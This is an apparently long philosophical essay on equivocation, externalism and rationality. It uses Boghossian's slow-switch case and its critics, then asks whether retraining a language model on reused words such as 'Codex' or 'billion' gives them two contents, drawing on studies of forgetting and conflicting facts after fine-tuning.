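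Boghossian says that Sorensen and Faria both deny that Peter is rational, but according to De Sá Pereira, Faria accuses unlucky reasoners of irrationality while Sorensen says only that they are unlucky. Sorensen's own summary falls between these readings. People need excuses only for things they have done wrong, so if Peter's lack of control excuses him, he has still broken a rule of logic.

### Rationality without transparency

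Sainsbury and Tye think Peter needs no excuse. In *Seven Puzzles of Thought* (2012), they hold that a concept's origin makes it the concept it is, and that a person may be unable to tell by reflection whether two of her concepts have the same origin. They accept that a rational person can therefore hold contradictory thoughts or draw an invalid inference, as long as she had good reason to think her thoughts were in order. They compare Peter with someone who does the wrong thing after sensibly considering everything he knew. A doctor who prescribes penicillin because the patient's records wrongly show no allergy has harmed the patient, but his deliberation was faultless.

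Boghossian takes their proposal to be that a person is rational if she either avoids simple contradictions and fallacies or rationally believes that her thoughts contain none. Peter does only the second.

Boghossian finds three problems with this. The first is that it requires Peter to have a sophisticated belief. He doesn't know that he has two concepts, so he can't simply think that water is twater. He has to think something like "the concept I would express by 'water' in the first premise is the concept I would express by 'water' in the second." To think that, he needs a public language, the concept of a concept, and some idea of when two concepts are the same. Many people who could end up in Peter's situation have never had such a thought.

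The second problem is a regress. Kripke's Peter infers that the pianist and the prime minister are different people, and so that he has two concepts. We need to know whether he was rational to infer this. Sainsbury and Tye have given up the requirement that a rational inference be logically sound, so they would have to say that either his inference was good or he has a further rational belief that it was. The same question then arises about the further belief, and so on.

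Third, a belief about concepts is itself made up of concepts. Suppose Peter has lived so long among people who use "concept" differently that the word has two contents in his thinking. Then his belief that his two concepts are the same might itself involve an equivocation. Boghossian concludes that a belief must meet some standard itself to be rational, and can't get its rationality from a belief about it.

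Sainsbury and Tye conceded much of this in a postscript to the paperback edition. They now require only that Peter *treat* his two uses of "water" as uses of one concept, not that he have a belief about his concepts. His behaviour shows that he does treat them this way. For example, he accepts the argument about Pavarotti, and he would see no important difference if someone replaced the second "water" with "it". They add that you can be rational in not believing something you have never considered. You have probably never considered whether the book in your hands will explode in ten seconds, but you are rational in not believing that it will. In the same way, Peter is rational in not believing that somebody has moved him to another planet.

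### The careless pundit

Boghossian has some sympathy for this revised view. He thinks that anyone who draws an inference must in some way take her premises to support her conclusion, which is close to treating two uses as the same. But he doesn't see how to distinguish people who are justified in doing this from people who are just careless. He mentions a pundit, shown on a satirical news programme, who complained about America's culture of dependence and said that he had once been on welfare and food stamps and that nobody had helped him. The pundit behaved as if he hadn't contradicted himself, and he plainly wasn't justified in doing so.

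If people were justified in any inference they are inclined to make and have no reason to doubt, the pundit would be justified too. One could also require that the inference still seem valid after the person has thought it over. Boghossian says that the pundit may be a counterexample to this as well, and that the proposal now depends on Peter's having the opinion that his argument is valid. Opinions are made up of concepts, so the earlier problems return.

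We might answer that the pundit could see his contradiction but Peter couldn't see his. Boghossian won't accept this answer, because it assumes that a thinker can have contradictions she can't see, and the question was whether that makes sense.

He is right that Sainsbury and Tye need to explain the difference, but he seems to ask too much of them. They claim only that *some* contradictions are hidden from reflection. With a moment's thought, the pundit could have remembered that food stamps are a form of help. If he thought hard about what "help" means and still noticed nothing, we would start to wonder whether he understood the word. The version that requires reflection therefore handles the pundit as Boghossian describes him. It is harder to say how much reflection a person must do. If that depends on how easily she could have found the mistake, the view is close to Faria's account of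 excuses, except that it counts only what she could find by thinking.

De Sá Pereira objects instead that Peter's argument equivocates whether he believes that he has one concept or merely behaves as if he did. Sainsbury and Tye can agree, since they are defending Peter's rationality, not the validity of his argument. De Sá Pereira also reports that they still think new concepts replace old ones after a switch, and that they accept cohabitation only for the sake of discussion. If so, they need their account of rationality more for Kripke's Peter, who was never moved, than for the traveller.

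### Williamson's argument

Boghossian assumes that a rational person can always tell when two of her present thoughts share a concept. Struble notes that this is very close to saying that sameness of content is what Timothy Williamson calls a luminous condition, meaning that anyone in it is in a position to know that she is. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson argues that no interesting condition is luminous, not even feeling cold.

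Imagine a woman who feels very cold at dawn and warms up so slowly that by noon she feels hot. All morning she is thinking about how she feels. Divide the morning into moments a millisecond apart, and number them from 0 at dawn to *n* at noon. The argument is:

1. At moment 0, she feels cold.
2. If she feels cold at a moment *i*, she knows at *i* that she feels cold. (This holds if feeling cold is luminous.)
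3. If she knows at *i* that she feels cold, then she still feels cold at moment *i* + 1.
4. So she feels cold at moment 1, and therefore at moment 2, and so on up to moment *n*.

But at moment *n* she feels hot, so either step 2 or step 3 is false. Williamson defends step 3. The woman can't detect the change in a single millisecond, and she is almost exactly as confident at one moment as at the next. If she had stopped feeling cold by moment *i* + 1, her confidence then would be misplaced, and her nearly identical confidence a millisecond earlier would have been right only by luck, which isn't enough for knowledge. So step 2 must be false, and there are moments when she feels cold but can't know it.

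A critic might reject step 3 instead. Perhaps feeling cold and judging that one feels cold are so closely connected that they stop at the same instant. But a similar claim about the contents of Peter's thoughts would be hard to defend if externalists are right about what fixes those contents.

Peter's move to Twin Earth produces a similar series. On his first day there, his everyday "water" has the same content as the "water" in his memories. Years later the contents differ, although nothing seemed to change from one day to the next. If he could always know when the contents matched, and if such knowledge needs a margin of safety like the woman's, then they would have to match forever.

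This version of the argument assumes that contents change as externalists say, so it won't persuade Boghossian to accept externalism. An example everyone could accept would need a word whose sense drifts for reasons inside the speaker, with no clear point where the old sense becomes a new one. De Sá Pereira reports that Sorensen attacked transparency with vague ambiguities of roughly this kind. De Sá Pereira doesn't find them convincing, because internalists can admit that transparency fails for vague cases and still insist on it for the simple inferences they care about.

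The same limitation applies to Williamson's argument. Its hidden cases lie near a boundary, where someone almost doesn't feel cold or two contents almost don't match. Someone who has lived on Twin Earth for forty years is far from any boundary, but he still can't tell whether his contents match. Boghossian could weaken his principle and ask only that a rational person be able to know when two contents *clearly* match or clearly differ. Williamson's argument wouldn't count against this weaker principle, and Peter would still violate it. But Boghossian would have to give up the idea that thinkers have perfect access to their contents, and it becomes harder to say why the weaker kind of access should be essential to rationality.

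### Warrant without validity

Mikkel Gerken defends Peter in another way, which Madison illustrates in a review of Gerken's 2013 book, *Epistemic Reasoning and the Mental*. On Earth, Peter learned that some apples are red. Twin Earth has no apples, only a fruit that he can't distinguish from them. After acquiring the local concept there, he thinks that all "apples" are sweet and concludes that something is both red and sweet. His premises are about two kinds of fruit, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Gerken thinks that Peter still has warrant for it, meaning that it is rational for him to believe it.

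If so, an argument doesn't have to be valid to give us warrant for its conclusion. Most philosophers would want validity because warrant ought to be connected with truth by more than luck. Gerken agrees that luck isn't enough. He mentions a man who believes whatever a tabloid horoscope predicts. The man's beliefs all happen to come true, but he has no warrant for them. Gerken thinks Peter is in a better position because, unlike the horoscope reader, he is using a competence that would have led him to reason validly in normal circumstances.

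Much then depends on what "normal" means. Gerken can't say that circumstances are normal whenever a person is in the environment that gave her concepts their contents, since she might be there and suffering from illusions. But he says that she must at least be in her normal environment. Madison replies with a planet that has real water, apples and aluminium but where no people ever evolved. An astronaut crashes there and thinks how lucky he is to have water to drink and aluminium for repairs. He isn't in his normal environment, but he seems to know these things as well as anyone could.

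Madison also doubts that warrant needs protection from luck. Perhaps the horoscope reader lacks warrant because horoscopes are *notoriously* unreliable, and he should have known it. Gerken himself allows that a person can have warrant for a belief that is true only by luck and so isn't knowledge. If Madison is right, it would be enough to say that Peter used a form of reasoning that gives people warrant, without explaining this by how it performs in normal conditions. But then we would no longer have an explanation of why some forms of reasoning give warrant and others don't.

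### Translucent content

Struble thinks that a rational person can avoid equivocation a priori except in very abnormal surroundings, and he describes content as *translucent* rather than transparent. In one of his abnormal cases, someone replaces all the tigers in a woman's surroundings with "tiggers", a different species that looks and behaves the same. She may end up with thoughts about both animals and equivocate between them, even though she reasons as carefully as before.

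He raises the same objection against Gerken as against Lawlor, who bases our warrant on how we sort information. He thinks both rely too much on how good people are at discovering which things in the world are identical. We could test that skill only by experience, so it can't explain why we may combine two thoughts without consulting experience. On his own account, a thinker only needs to be able to tell by reflection which of her thoughts her reason has connected.

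Here too, a lot depends on what "normal" means. Peter Ludlow thinks that switches are common. *Conceptual Equivocation and Epistemic Relevance* reports that he concluded we have to take the possibility of a switch seriously when we ask what people know. If "normal" means "usual" and Ludlow is right, it may often be normal to equivocate. If it means the conditions in which our abilities work as they should, Struble's principle is safer, but then we can't infer from it how often people are in those conditions.

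### Warrant that evidence can take away

A warrant can be a priori and still depend on whether anybody has moved Peter to another planet, because the source of a warrant doesn't settle what could destroy it. Suppose a woman works out in her head that 17 times 23 is 391. She makes no observations, so her warrant is a priori. Then her doctor tells her that the pills she took this morning make people bad at arithmetic but leave them as confident as ever. She ought to stop trusting her answer until she has checked it some other way. The doctor's evidence has taken away her warrant, even though the warrant didn't come from observation. Philosophers call a warrant that can be lost in this way defeasible.

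Her warrant could be a priori even though it depended on her not having heard about the pills. The lack of a warning was a condition of her having the warrant, but it wasn't one of her reasons. She didn't infer that her sum was right from the fact that nobody had told her about any pills. According to Struble, reason works in the same way when it connects two thoughts. It stays sensitive to signs that something is abnormal and goes ahead if there are none.

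Ruth Millikan disagrees. She thinks our warrant for treating two thoughts as being about the same thing could be a priori only if content were transparent. Since content isn't transparent, she concludes that this warrant must always be empirical. Struble reports that John Campbell holds a partly similar view. Struble thinks Millikan, Campbell and Boghossian all overestimate how much we lose if externalism is true, because they never consider translucency.

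Millikan's view has a problem if it means that people need evidence before they combine two beliefs. To collect evidence that his two uses of "water" match, Peter would have to put together several observations of one liquid, which he can do only if he already treats them as being about the same liquid. Millikan could avoid this problem by saying that his warrant comes from a skill learned through experience, not from evidence that he could state as an argument. She and Struble would then disagree about where a thinker with no warning of a switch gets this warrant, but they could still agree that having good evidence of a switch removes it.

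If the people who moved Peter confessed, or a chemist reported on the two lakes, Peter would have a reason to stop combining his beliefs about "water", even if he didn't know which of his thoughts were about which liquid. Hearing that philosophers tell stories about Twin Earth wouldn't be enough, just as a film about a bank robbery isn't evidence that someone has robbed your bank. Learning that people in his position are often moved would be somewhere in between.

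The evidence needn't be true. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* describes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who has argued that we get no justification from inferring whatever best explains our observations. Suppose he is wrong, and a student hands him an essay that matches a published paper word for word. He infers, as anyone would, that the student copied it. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* suggests that anyone else would be justified in inferring this, but van Fraassen isn't, because he believes that inferences of this sort are no good and makes one anyway. It also argues that such a belief can remove a person's justification even when she has no good reason to hold it.

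If this is right, a valid argument is neither necessary nor sufficient for warrant. Suppose a man has never left Earth, but his friends convince him as a joke that somebody has switched him. His old argument about the two lakes is valid and its premises are true, but he is no longer justified in drawing the conclusion. The Peter who really was switched, and who hasn't heard about it, argues invalidly, but on Gerken's view he still has warrant for his conclusion.

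### Fault, before and after a warning

All of these philosophers can say that Peter makes a logical mistake, but they disagree about whether it is his fault. Faria excuses him because he couldn't have found out. Sorensen thinks this kind of excuse often works but sometimes fails. Sainsbury and Tye hold that Peter is as rational as anyone else, and Struble and Gerken agree that a rational person can equivocate. In a 2024 abstract on PhilArchive, Karl Bergman argues against a view, held by many philosophers, that makes it easy to excuse Peter. On this view, people can be to blame for being irrational only if their rationality depends solely on how things look from their own point of view. Bergman argues that if rationality depended solely on that, nobody could be to blame for being irrational. The pundit illustrates the worry, since nothing seemed wrong to him either.

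Once somebody gives Peter a credible warning, he is at fault if he goes on as before. For Faria, this is because he ignores information he now has. Sainsbury and Tye can say that he has a reason to doubt that the argument is valid, which they said he lacked without the warning. On Struble's account, he has evidence that his situation is abnormal, and his reasoning should respond to it.

As Burge grants, Peter can't tell from the warning which of his thoughts are about water and which are about twater. But he can avoid the fallacy without knowing this if he thinks of each liquid as the one in a particular lake and leaves open whether they are the same. To conclude that both lakes hold the same liquid, he now needs evidence for a premise he used to take for granted.

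He can be careful about new arguments, but it is harder for him to repair what he already believes. Over the years he has probably drawn thousands of conclusions about what is safe to drink, what rusts iron and what puts out fires. Some combined a fact he learned on Earth with a fact he learned on Twin Earth, and he will have forgotten how he reached most of them, so he cannot tell by reflection which ones he should give up.

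## Whether retraining can give one word two contents in a model

Boghossian's case against externalism begins with the claim that once Peter has lived on Twin Earth for long enough, his word "Pavarotti" comes to refer to a different man. The parallel claim about a language model is that a word in its output can come to refer to something new when a developer retrains the model on text that uses the word differently. This is possible only if the model's words refer to anything at all, which some philosophers and linguists deny. It also requires a change in what the word refers to, and much of what goes out of date between two training phases involves no such change.

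### Changed facts, changed champions and changed words

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on text from before the end of 2021 and then fine-tunes it on text from early 2025. Here are three arguments that combine a sentence from each phase:

| What changed | From pretraining | From fine-tuning | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | Finland does not belong to NATO | NATO's treaty protects only its members | NATO's treaty does not protect Finland |
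| Who fits a description | The current world chess champion is Norwegian | The current world chess champion is a teenager | A Norwegian teenager is world chess champion |
| What a word refers to | OpenAI released Codex in 2021 | Codex is an agent that edits a project's files and tests the result by itself | In 2021 OpenAI released an agent that edits a project's files and tests the result by itself |

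All three conclusions were false in early 2025, but only the third argument equivocates. Finland joined NATO in April 2023. The word "Finland" stood for the same country before and after, so the first argument is valid, but one of its premises is no longer true.

The second argument depends on the word "current". Magnus Carlsen, a Norwegian, held the chess title in 2021, and Gukesh Dommaraju won it in December 2024 at the age of eighteen. Sorensen might count this as an equivocation, since he says the same of the woman who thinks "it is hot here" in one place and "it is humid here" in another. But the phrase follows one rule throughout, picking out whoever holds the title at the time. If we judge the whole argument as someone gives it in 2025, as Kaplan recommends for such words, it is valid and its first premise is false. Adding a date would repair the premise, since the champion in 2021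 was Norwegian.

Adding a date doesn't repair the argument about Codex, because its first premise already has one and is as true now as it was in 2021. That year OpenAI gave the name "Codex" to a language model it had trained to write computer code. It withdrew the model from general use in 2023, and in 2025 it gave the same name to a coding agent, a program that carries out a programming task in many steps, with a newer language model choosing each step. So both premises are true, but they are about different things.

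Finding that the descriptions have changed is not enough to show that a word has changed. We also have to decide whether one thing changed or a second thing took over its name. Consider this argument: Volkswagen released the Golf in 1974; the Golf has a touchscreen; so in 1974 Volkswagen released a car with a touchscreen. The mistake here is about time, because the Golf is a single line of cars that later gained touchscreens. Someone could object that Codex is likewise one product that OpenAI rebuilt. That is harder to defend, because OpenAI dropped the first Codex two years before it launched the second, and the two are different kinds of thing.

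### If a model's words refer to nothing

Equivocation requires two contents, so a model whose words have none can't equivocate. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form, meaning the marks themselves, such as ink, pixels or bytes, has no way to learn meaning. A model trained only on text receives only these marks. According to Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between the marks and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

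Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a more sweeping argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). If a speaker called Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention decides whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If she says that there is something in the boot, her intention also decides whether she is speaking British English, in which a boot can be part of a car, or Canadian English, in which it is footwear. The intention needn't be deliberate. It is enough that one of the two concepts she expresses with "bat" caused her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that nothing in a language model can settle what its words mean in this way. They compare its output to an ant's trail that happens to look like a sentence, and say that readers give the trail "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it.

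On this view, only readers can make a mistake about Codex. A reader who takes the first "Codex" to mean the old model and the second to mean the agent learns two truths and has no reason to accept the conclusion. A reader who has heard of only one Codex forms a false belief. The practical problem is the same as before, but the model has not committed a fallacy.

One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever sort of bat the text is about, but this is true only of the first step. Most language models look up one starting vector for each token and then recompute it many times using the surrounding tokens. By the end, "bat" has a different vector in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. Rhee relies on this kind of processing to explain how a model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. This processing shows that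 something in the model can vary with the sense of a word, as Sita's two concepts do, though it doesn't show that the model has intentions.

### Reference inherited from the writers

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to resist Bender and Koller's conclusion. One could argue that meaning doesn't always require reference, or that a model's words get their reference through causal or historical relations to the world.

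Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, develop the second idea. In their example, a student called Luke knows nothing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads one sentence, which wrongly credits Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke repeats the claim in a text message. He has said something false about Peano, although his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Kurt Gödel instead. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model trained on the same sentence may be in Luke's position. Its input consists of strings of symbols, but people had used those strings to refer to things, and this history may be enough for the model's words to refer too. They think the answer depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, and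 perhaps on whether it can have a minimal, unspoken intention to use words as that community does.

If externalists are right, the name "Codex" has a different history in each phase. According to Kripke, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark has not inherited the old reference. OpenAI did much the same when it reused "Codex" in 2025, so uses of the name in the pretraining and fine-tuning texts trace back to different acts of naming.

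A model's outputs are harder to assign to one history than Peter's memories are. His memory of the lake came from one singer and his memory of the concert from the other, whereas each word a model produces depends on weights that both phases adjusted. We could assign a word to the history whose texts made the difference. If the model would not have produced "OpenAI released Codex in 2021" without the articles from 2021, then "Codex" in that sentence plausibly belongs to the older history. By the same test, "Codex" in the second premise belongs to the newer one, so the model equivocates. In many sentences, though, both sets of texts will have contributed. Mandelkern and Linzen accept in a footnote that a model may belong to many speech communities and that its reference may be very indeterminate as a result. They add that this is true of people too, to a lesser degree.

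Boghossian remarks that, if Burge is right, people acquire two concepts for one word "all the time" as they drift between communities. Pretraining exposes a model to text from more communities than a person could visit in a lifetime, including Canadians and Britons, who may mean different things by "boots". So a single training phase could give one word two contents, and a second phase only adds another way for this to happen.

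But Burge's view depends on deference, and it is unclear what a model defers to. If it defers to whoever it is talking to now, then every "Codex" it produces for a software developer in 2025 refers to the agent. This would be Tye's replacement account, on which the argument is valid and the first premise is false.

On Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's view, as Rhee explains it, a model's internal states refer to things in the world if they carry information about those things and a history of selection has given them the function of doing so. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, report that for current models, more or less only the phase in which people rate the model's answers provides such a history, because the raters hold the model to a standard of truth. What "Codex" refers to would then depend on which answers the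 raters rewarded. If they rewarded only correct answers about the agent, the word would have one function, however many articles about the old model were in the pretraining data. If they also rewarded correct answers about the company's history, it might have two. Lederman and Mahowald object that models produce text that seems just as meaningful before any such rating.

### The dominant source

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are also externalists, but they don't think a theory made for human speakers will fit a machine unchanged. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they adapt Gareth Evans's idea that a name refers to the dominant source of the information a speaker associates with it. Evans imagined a village where a boy nicknamed "Turnip" leaves home. Many years later a different man settles there, and the older villagers take him for the boy and call him "Turnip". At first most of what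 they associate with the name comes from the boy. As they see more of the newcomer, he becomes the dominant source, and the name comes to refer to him. Cappelen and Dever apply this to an imaginary credit-rating program. The program refers to an applicant called Lucie if she is the dominant source of the information it has collected in one "file". If someone adds enough information from another person, the file can come to refer to that person instead.

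Retraining can therefore change what a word refers to, but only for the whole file at once. When the agent becomes the dominant source of the "Codex" file, the old information stays in the file and becomes misinformation about the agent. "OpenAI released Codex in 2021" is then false, and the argument is valid. The change can happen before most of the text is about the agent, because on Evans's account some information carries more weight than other information.

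Cappelen and Dever think that the weighting depends partly on us. They describe a system that receives data about the United States economy and reports on "the economic outlook". Over time it concentrates on the Californian part of the data, though the data as a whole stay the same. On their view, whether its reports are now about California depends on which interpretation would give its users the most knowledge, and so on what they want to know. The implications of this principle for Codex are unclear. Applied one sentence at a time, it seems to favour two referents, because the user then learns two truths. But a user who trusts the model's conclusion would be worse off with two referents.

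Cappelen and Dever's example of a cancer detector shows how hard it can be to tell whether a word has changed its meaning or a program has changed its judgments about the same subject. Doctors train the program on labelled cases, and it then keeps adjusting its own categories until it often disagrees with the original labels. It may have become better than the doctors at detecting cancer, in which case its reports are still about cancer and some of the labels were mistaken. Or "cancer" may lump together several different diseases, and the program may now be tracking a better category. Or it may be tracking some unimportant feature of the blood. In the last two cases, its reports may have a new subject. Cappelen and Dever suspect that many questions like this have no answer until people settle on a way of talking about such systems.

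Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, while a model has one vector for the name. Either the vector has no dominant source, or its dominant source is a famous boxer, in which case the model refers to him even when it is telling another Muhammad his credit score. Cappelen and Dever already allow files to divide, so they could reply that a name can have more than one file, just as someone with two friends called Anna keeps separate information about each. But a model with two "Codex" files has two contents for one word, so the equivocation returns. On their view, then, whether retraining replaces a content or adds one depends on how many files the network has for the word.

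### Copies with many originals

Lederman and Mahowald start from the idea that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written without adding anything. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did. They call this derivative reference, and they extend it to new sentences in stages. The simplest model they consider copies words at random from its training text. If it copies "Codex" from a 2021 article, the copy refers to the old model, as anyone could find out by tracing the word to its source. But the model's sentences would be meaningless, because their words are combined by chance. A modern model's sentences are coherent because the sentences it was trained on were, and Lederman and Mahowald think this makes the new sentences meaningful.

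This explains how a sentence can be meaningful without settling which Codex it is about. "Codex can write a sorting function" makes sense about either one, and the model's output has no single original that we could look up to tell which is meant.

Lederman and Mahowald also doubt that copying is a complete explanation. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and describe him truthfully under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although probably nobody had ever used it for him. One simple explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to him. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if treating it as a rational agent that has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald argue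 that anyone who gives this theory some credence should count such cases as evidence that models have intentions.

If models do have intentions, these could settle what "Codex" refers to, as Sita's settle what "bat" refers to. But interpretationists look for the description that makes the system most rational, so they will usually credit a model with a false belief rather than a fallacy. They would probably say that the model's argument is valid but that it falsely believes there is only one Codex.

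### Narrow content in a network

Most of these theories leave open some question about what is inside the network. A network's narrow content would depend only on its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a network would hold its lasting beliefs in its weights and its active ones in its activations. He compares interpreting a network to the philosopher David Lewis's 1974 project of working out what someone believes, wants and means from the physical facts about them. A developer can read every weight and activation in a model, whereas nobody has all the physical facts about a person.

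The narrow content of one occurrence of "Codex" would be, roughly, the difference it makes to what the model computes next. Two occurrences would share a narrow content if the model applies what it has learned under one to the other. For example, we could tell the model that its user's company has banned Codex because Codex was withdrawn, and see whether the model then stops recommending the agent.

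Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against the related theory that a word's meaning is its role in reasoning. The rules for "and" fit a certain kind of electrical switch equally well, so following them isn't enough for a system to mean *and*. This is a good objection to a theory of what words mean, but it matters less here, because to judge whether an argument is valid in the narrow sense we only need to know whether the same sign recurs.

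This is hard to settle in a network. The token for "Codex" is the same each time, but spelling doesn't decide the matter, as the case of Kripke's Peter shows. The activations are almost never the same twice, because they depend on the surrounding text, so we would need to say how similar they must be to count as the same sign. Rhee thinks that a model has a "referential profile" of descriptions, uses and inferences for any subject, spread across many numbers that also encode other profiles. On Rhee's view, the context determines which part of the profile the model recovers. If so, the model may have no definite number of "Codex" signs. After retraining, the two profiles might be separate or partly merged, and how far they merge might vary from one question to the next.

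A narrow theorist can excuse Peter because nothing inside him distinguishes his two concepts of water. But a model learns different things about the two Codexes. If it has kept its concepts of them separate, its argument is invalid even by the narrow standard, so the excuse applies only if retraining has merged the two concepts.

### A thousandfold error

The word "billion" changed in Britain without anybody launching a product. The British government gave up the older sense, 10¹², for the American one, 10⁹, in its statistics in 1974, and nearly everyone in Britain now uses the American one. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on old British books and fine-tunes it on recent web pages, and the model puts these together:

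- Light travels about six billion miles in a year. (from an astronomer writing in the 1930s)
- Neptune is about 2.8 billion miles from the Sun. (from a recent web page)
- So sunlight takes about 2.8 ÷ 6 of a year to reach Neptune, which is about 170 days.

Both premises are true as their writers meant them. Written out in full, the calculation is 2.8 × 10⁹ ÷ (6 × 10¹²), or about 0.00047 of a year. That is about four hours, which is how long sunlight takes to reach Neptune, so the original answer is a thousand times too large.

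*Agent-Relative Fallacies* gives a similar example. Suzy belongs equally to an Australian community that uses "billion" in the old sense and an American one that uses it in the new sense, and she doesn't know exactly how many a billion is. In Australia she reads that the American national debt is $13 billion, and in America that Bill Gates is worth $53 billion. Both reports are true in the senses their writers intended. She concludes that Gates could easily pay off the debt, but in fact he could pay only about 0.4 per cent of it. If both communities had used the new sense, Suzy could have had exactly the same experiences, but her reasoning would have been valid and the report of the debt false.

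The same is true of models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but with entirely different meanings, and argue that a model trained on its writings could end up with the same weights as one trained on ours. So if externalists are right, two identical models could calculate the same wrong time for Neptune, one by equivocating and the other by relying on a misprint.

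Not every externalist theory can handle this example. Numbers don't cause anything, so 10¹² can't be the dominant source of anyone's information. According to Rhee, Koch's version of inherited reference covers names and what he calls paradigm terms, and it isn't obvious that number words are either. Mandelkern and Linzen's appeal to a community's use of a word fits "billion" better, although British writers changed over at different times, which complicates the appeal.

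### What the text gives away

On Twin Earth, Peter's new neighbours say everything about twater that he would say about water. "Codex" and "billion" are different, because each word's two meanings come up in different contexts. In articles from 2021, "Codex" appears near mentions of GPT-3, the model OpenAI built it from, and of completing a programmer's code. In articles from 2025, it appears near mentions of assigning tasks and reviewing finished work. A careful reader of both sets would soon suspect that the name referred to two different things, even if no article mentioned it.

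The signs are fainter with "billion", since one number looks much like another. But older British writers often wrote "a thousand million" for 10⁹, which would have been unnecessary if "billion" already meant that. The answer of 170 days for Neptune also conflicts with other facts. Sunlight reaches the Earth in a little over eight minutes, and Neptune is about thirty times as far from the Sun, so sunlight takes about four hours to get there. Somebody who knew this could see that the answer was wrong before finding out why.

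To put a model in Peter's position, a developer would have to fine-tune it on newspapers from Twin Earth, where people write about twater exactly as we write about water. More ordinary cases can come close. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a model on its own files, which mention a client called John Henderson, a divorced builder with an unpaid tax bill, and the pretraining text includes news reports about another divorced builder of the same name who also has an unpaid tax bill. The descriptions surrounding the name would then differ very little. Even where the descriptions differ a lot, as with Codex, the difference is in the documents, which the model retains only as changes to its weights.

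## Whether a model joins facts learned in different training phases

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a company's recent files, which mention that Anna's team uses Codex, the agent. The model's pretraining text mentioned that OpenAI built Codex from GPT-3, which is true of an older model also called Codex. If the fine-tuned model tells Anna that her team uses something OpenAI built from GPT-3, it has joined facts about two different things because they share a name. For this to happen, the model has to retain the older fact through fine-tuning and combine it with the newer one. Researchers have studied these two conditions separately, and nearly always with names that refer to only one thing.

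### What later training does to earlier facts

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models were trained repeatedly on the same sentence for each fact, in two formats. Others were trained on 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the researchers asked about the first nineteen. The models trained by repetition answered 1% of the questions correctly, and those trained on varied examples answered 46%.

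The way the researchers taught the later facts mattered most. In a second experiment, they taught a model one fact, then ten others, and then tested it on the first. If the ten later facts came as repeated sentences, the model correctly answered fewer than 10% of the questions about the first fact, regardless of how it had learned that fact. If they came as varied examples, it correctly answered between 44% and 48%.

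Some of the forgotten facts still affected the model's probabilities. O'Neill and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to a sentence stating each fact, before and after training. In 54 cases, a model trained by repetition failed every question about an earlier fact, but in the median of these cases 69% of the original rise in probability remained.

Tye means something different by replacement. After a slow switch, Peter still answers every question about "water" as fluently as before, and only what his answers are about has changed. The models' answers, by contrast, got worse. A test that counts correct answers can show that a model has lost a fact, but not that a word has changed its reference while the same facts remained associated with it.

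*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) offers an explanation of which facts a model forgets when it learns new ones. It treats a model as scoring every possible answer to a question and giving the one with the highest score. Suppose the model learns that various unfamiliar places are in Greece. Training raises the score of "Greece" for those places, and also raises it somewhat for other places that the model represents similarly. If the score rises enough for Milan, "Greece" overtakes "Italy" and the model no longer knows where Milan is. Across four experimental conditions, the overlap between old and new subjects before training correctly predicted how the conditions ranked by amount of forgetting.

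If that is right, a reused name is a hard case, since the two Codexes will overlap heavily unless the surrounding words distinguish them. The old release date is probably most at risk, because 2021 and 2025 are competing answers to the same question. An old fact with no competing answer in the new documents is more likely to survive, and an equivocation can use such facts. But training on contradictions can also damage unrelated facts. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) found that 1,000 contradicting updates to the much older GPT-2 models also impaired their recall of 2,000 unrelated facts.

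### Two answers in one model

Sometimes the old fact and the new one both survive. Researchers call this intra-memory conflict, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes as inconsistency within a model's stored knowledge that shows up when people word a question differently. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports how often it happened in one experiment. Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small open model, first answered questions about a set of real facts and then went through training on altered, false versions of them. The researchers tested it with ten prompts for each type of fact:

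| Answers after the second training | Share of the facts it had known | Nearest case of Peter's |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new answer | 29.1% | Replacement |
| Both answers | 37.2% | Cohabitation |
| Only the old answer | 12.2% | His first days on Twin Earth |
| Neither answer | 21.4% | None |

The model's case is only partly like Peter's. On the cohabitation account, Peter has beliefs about two liquids, and all of them may be true. The model has two rival answers about one subject, so one of them must be false, which is closer to a contradiction than to an equivocation. The test would also have trouble detecting fusion, because a one-word answer can't express a blend.

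Other studies count single answers instead of facts, and get lower figures. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) used ordinary fine-tuning with a small set of added weights to change facts in Qwen-3-4B. On reworded questions, the model gave the outdated answer between 3.6% and 9.8% of the time, depending on the data. After a series of updates, it did so 17.1% of the time, and a training method meant to suppress old answers reduced this to 7.7%.

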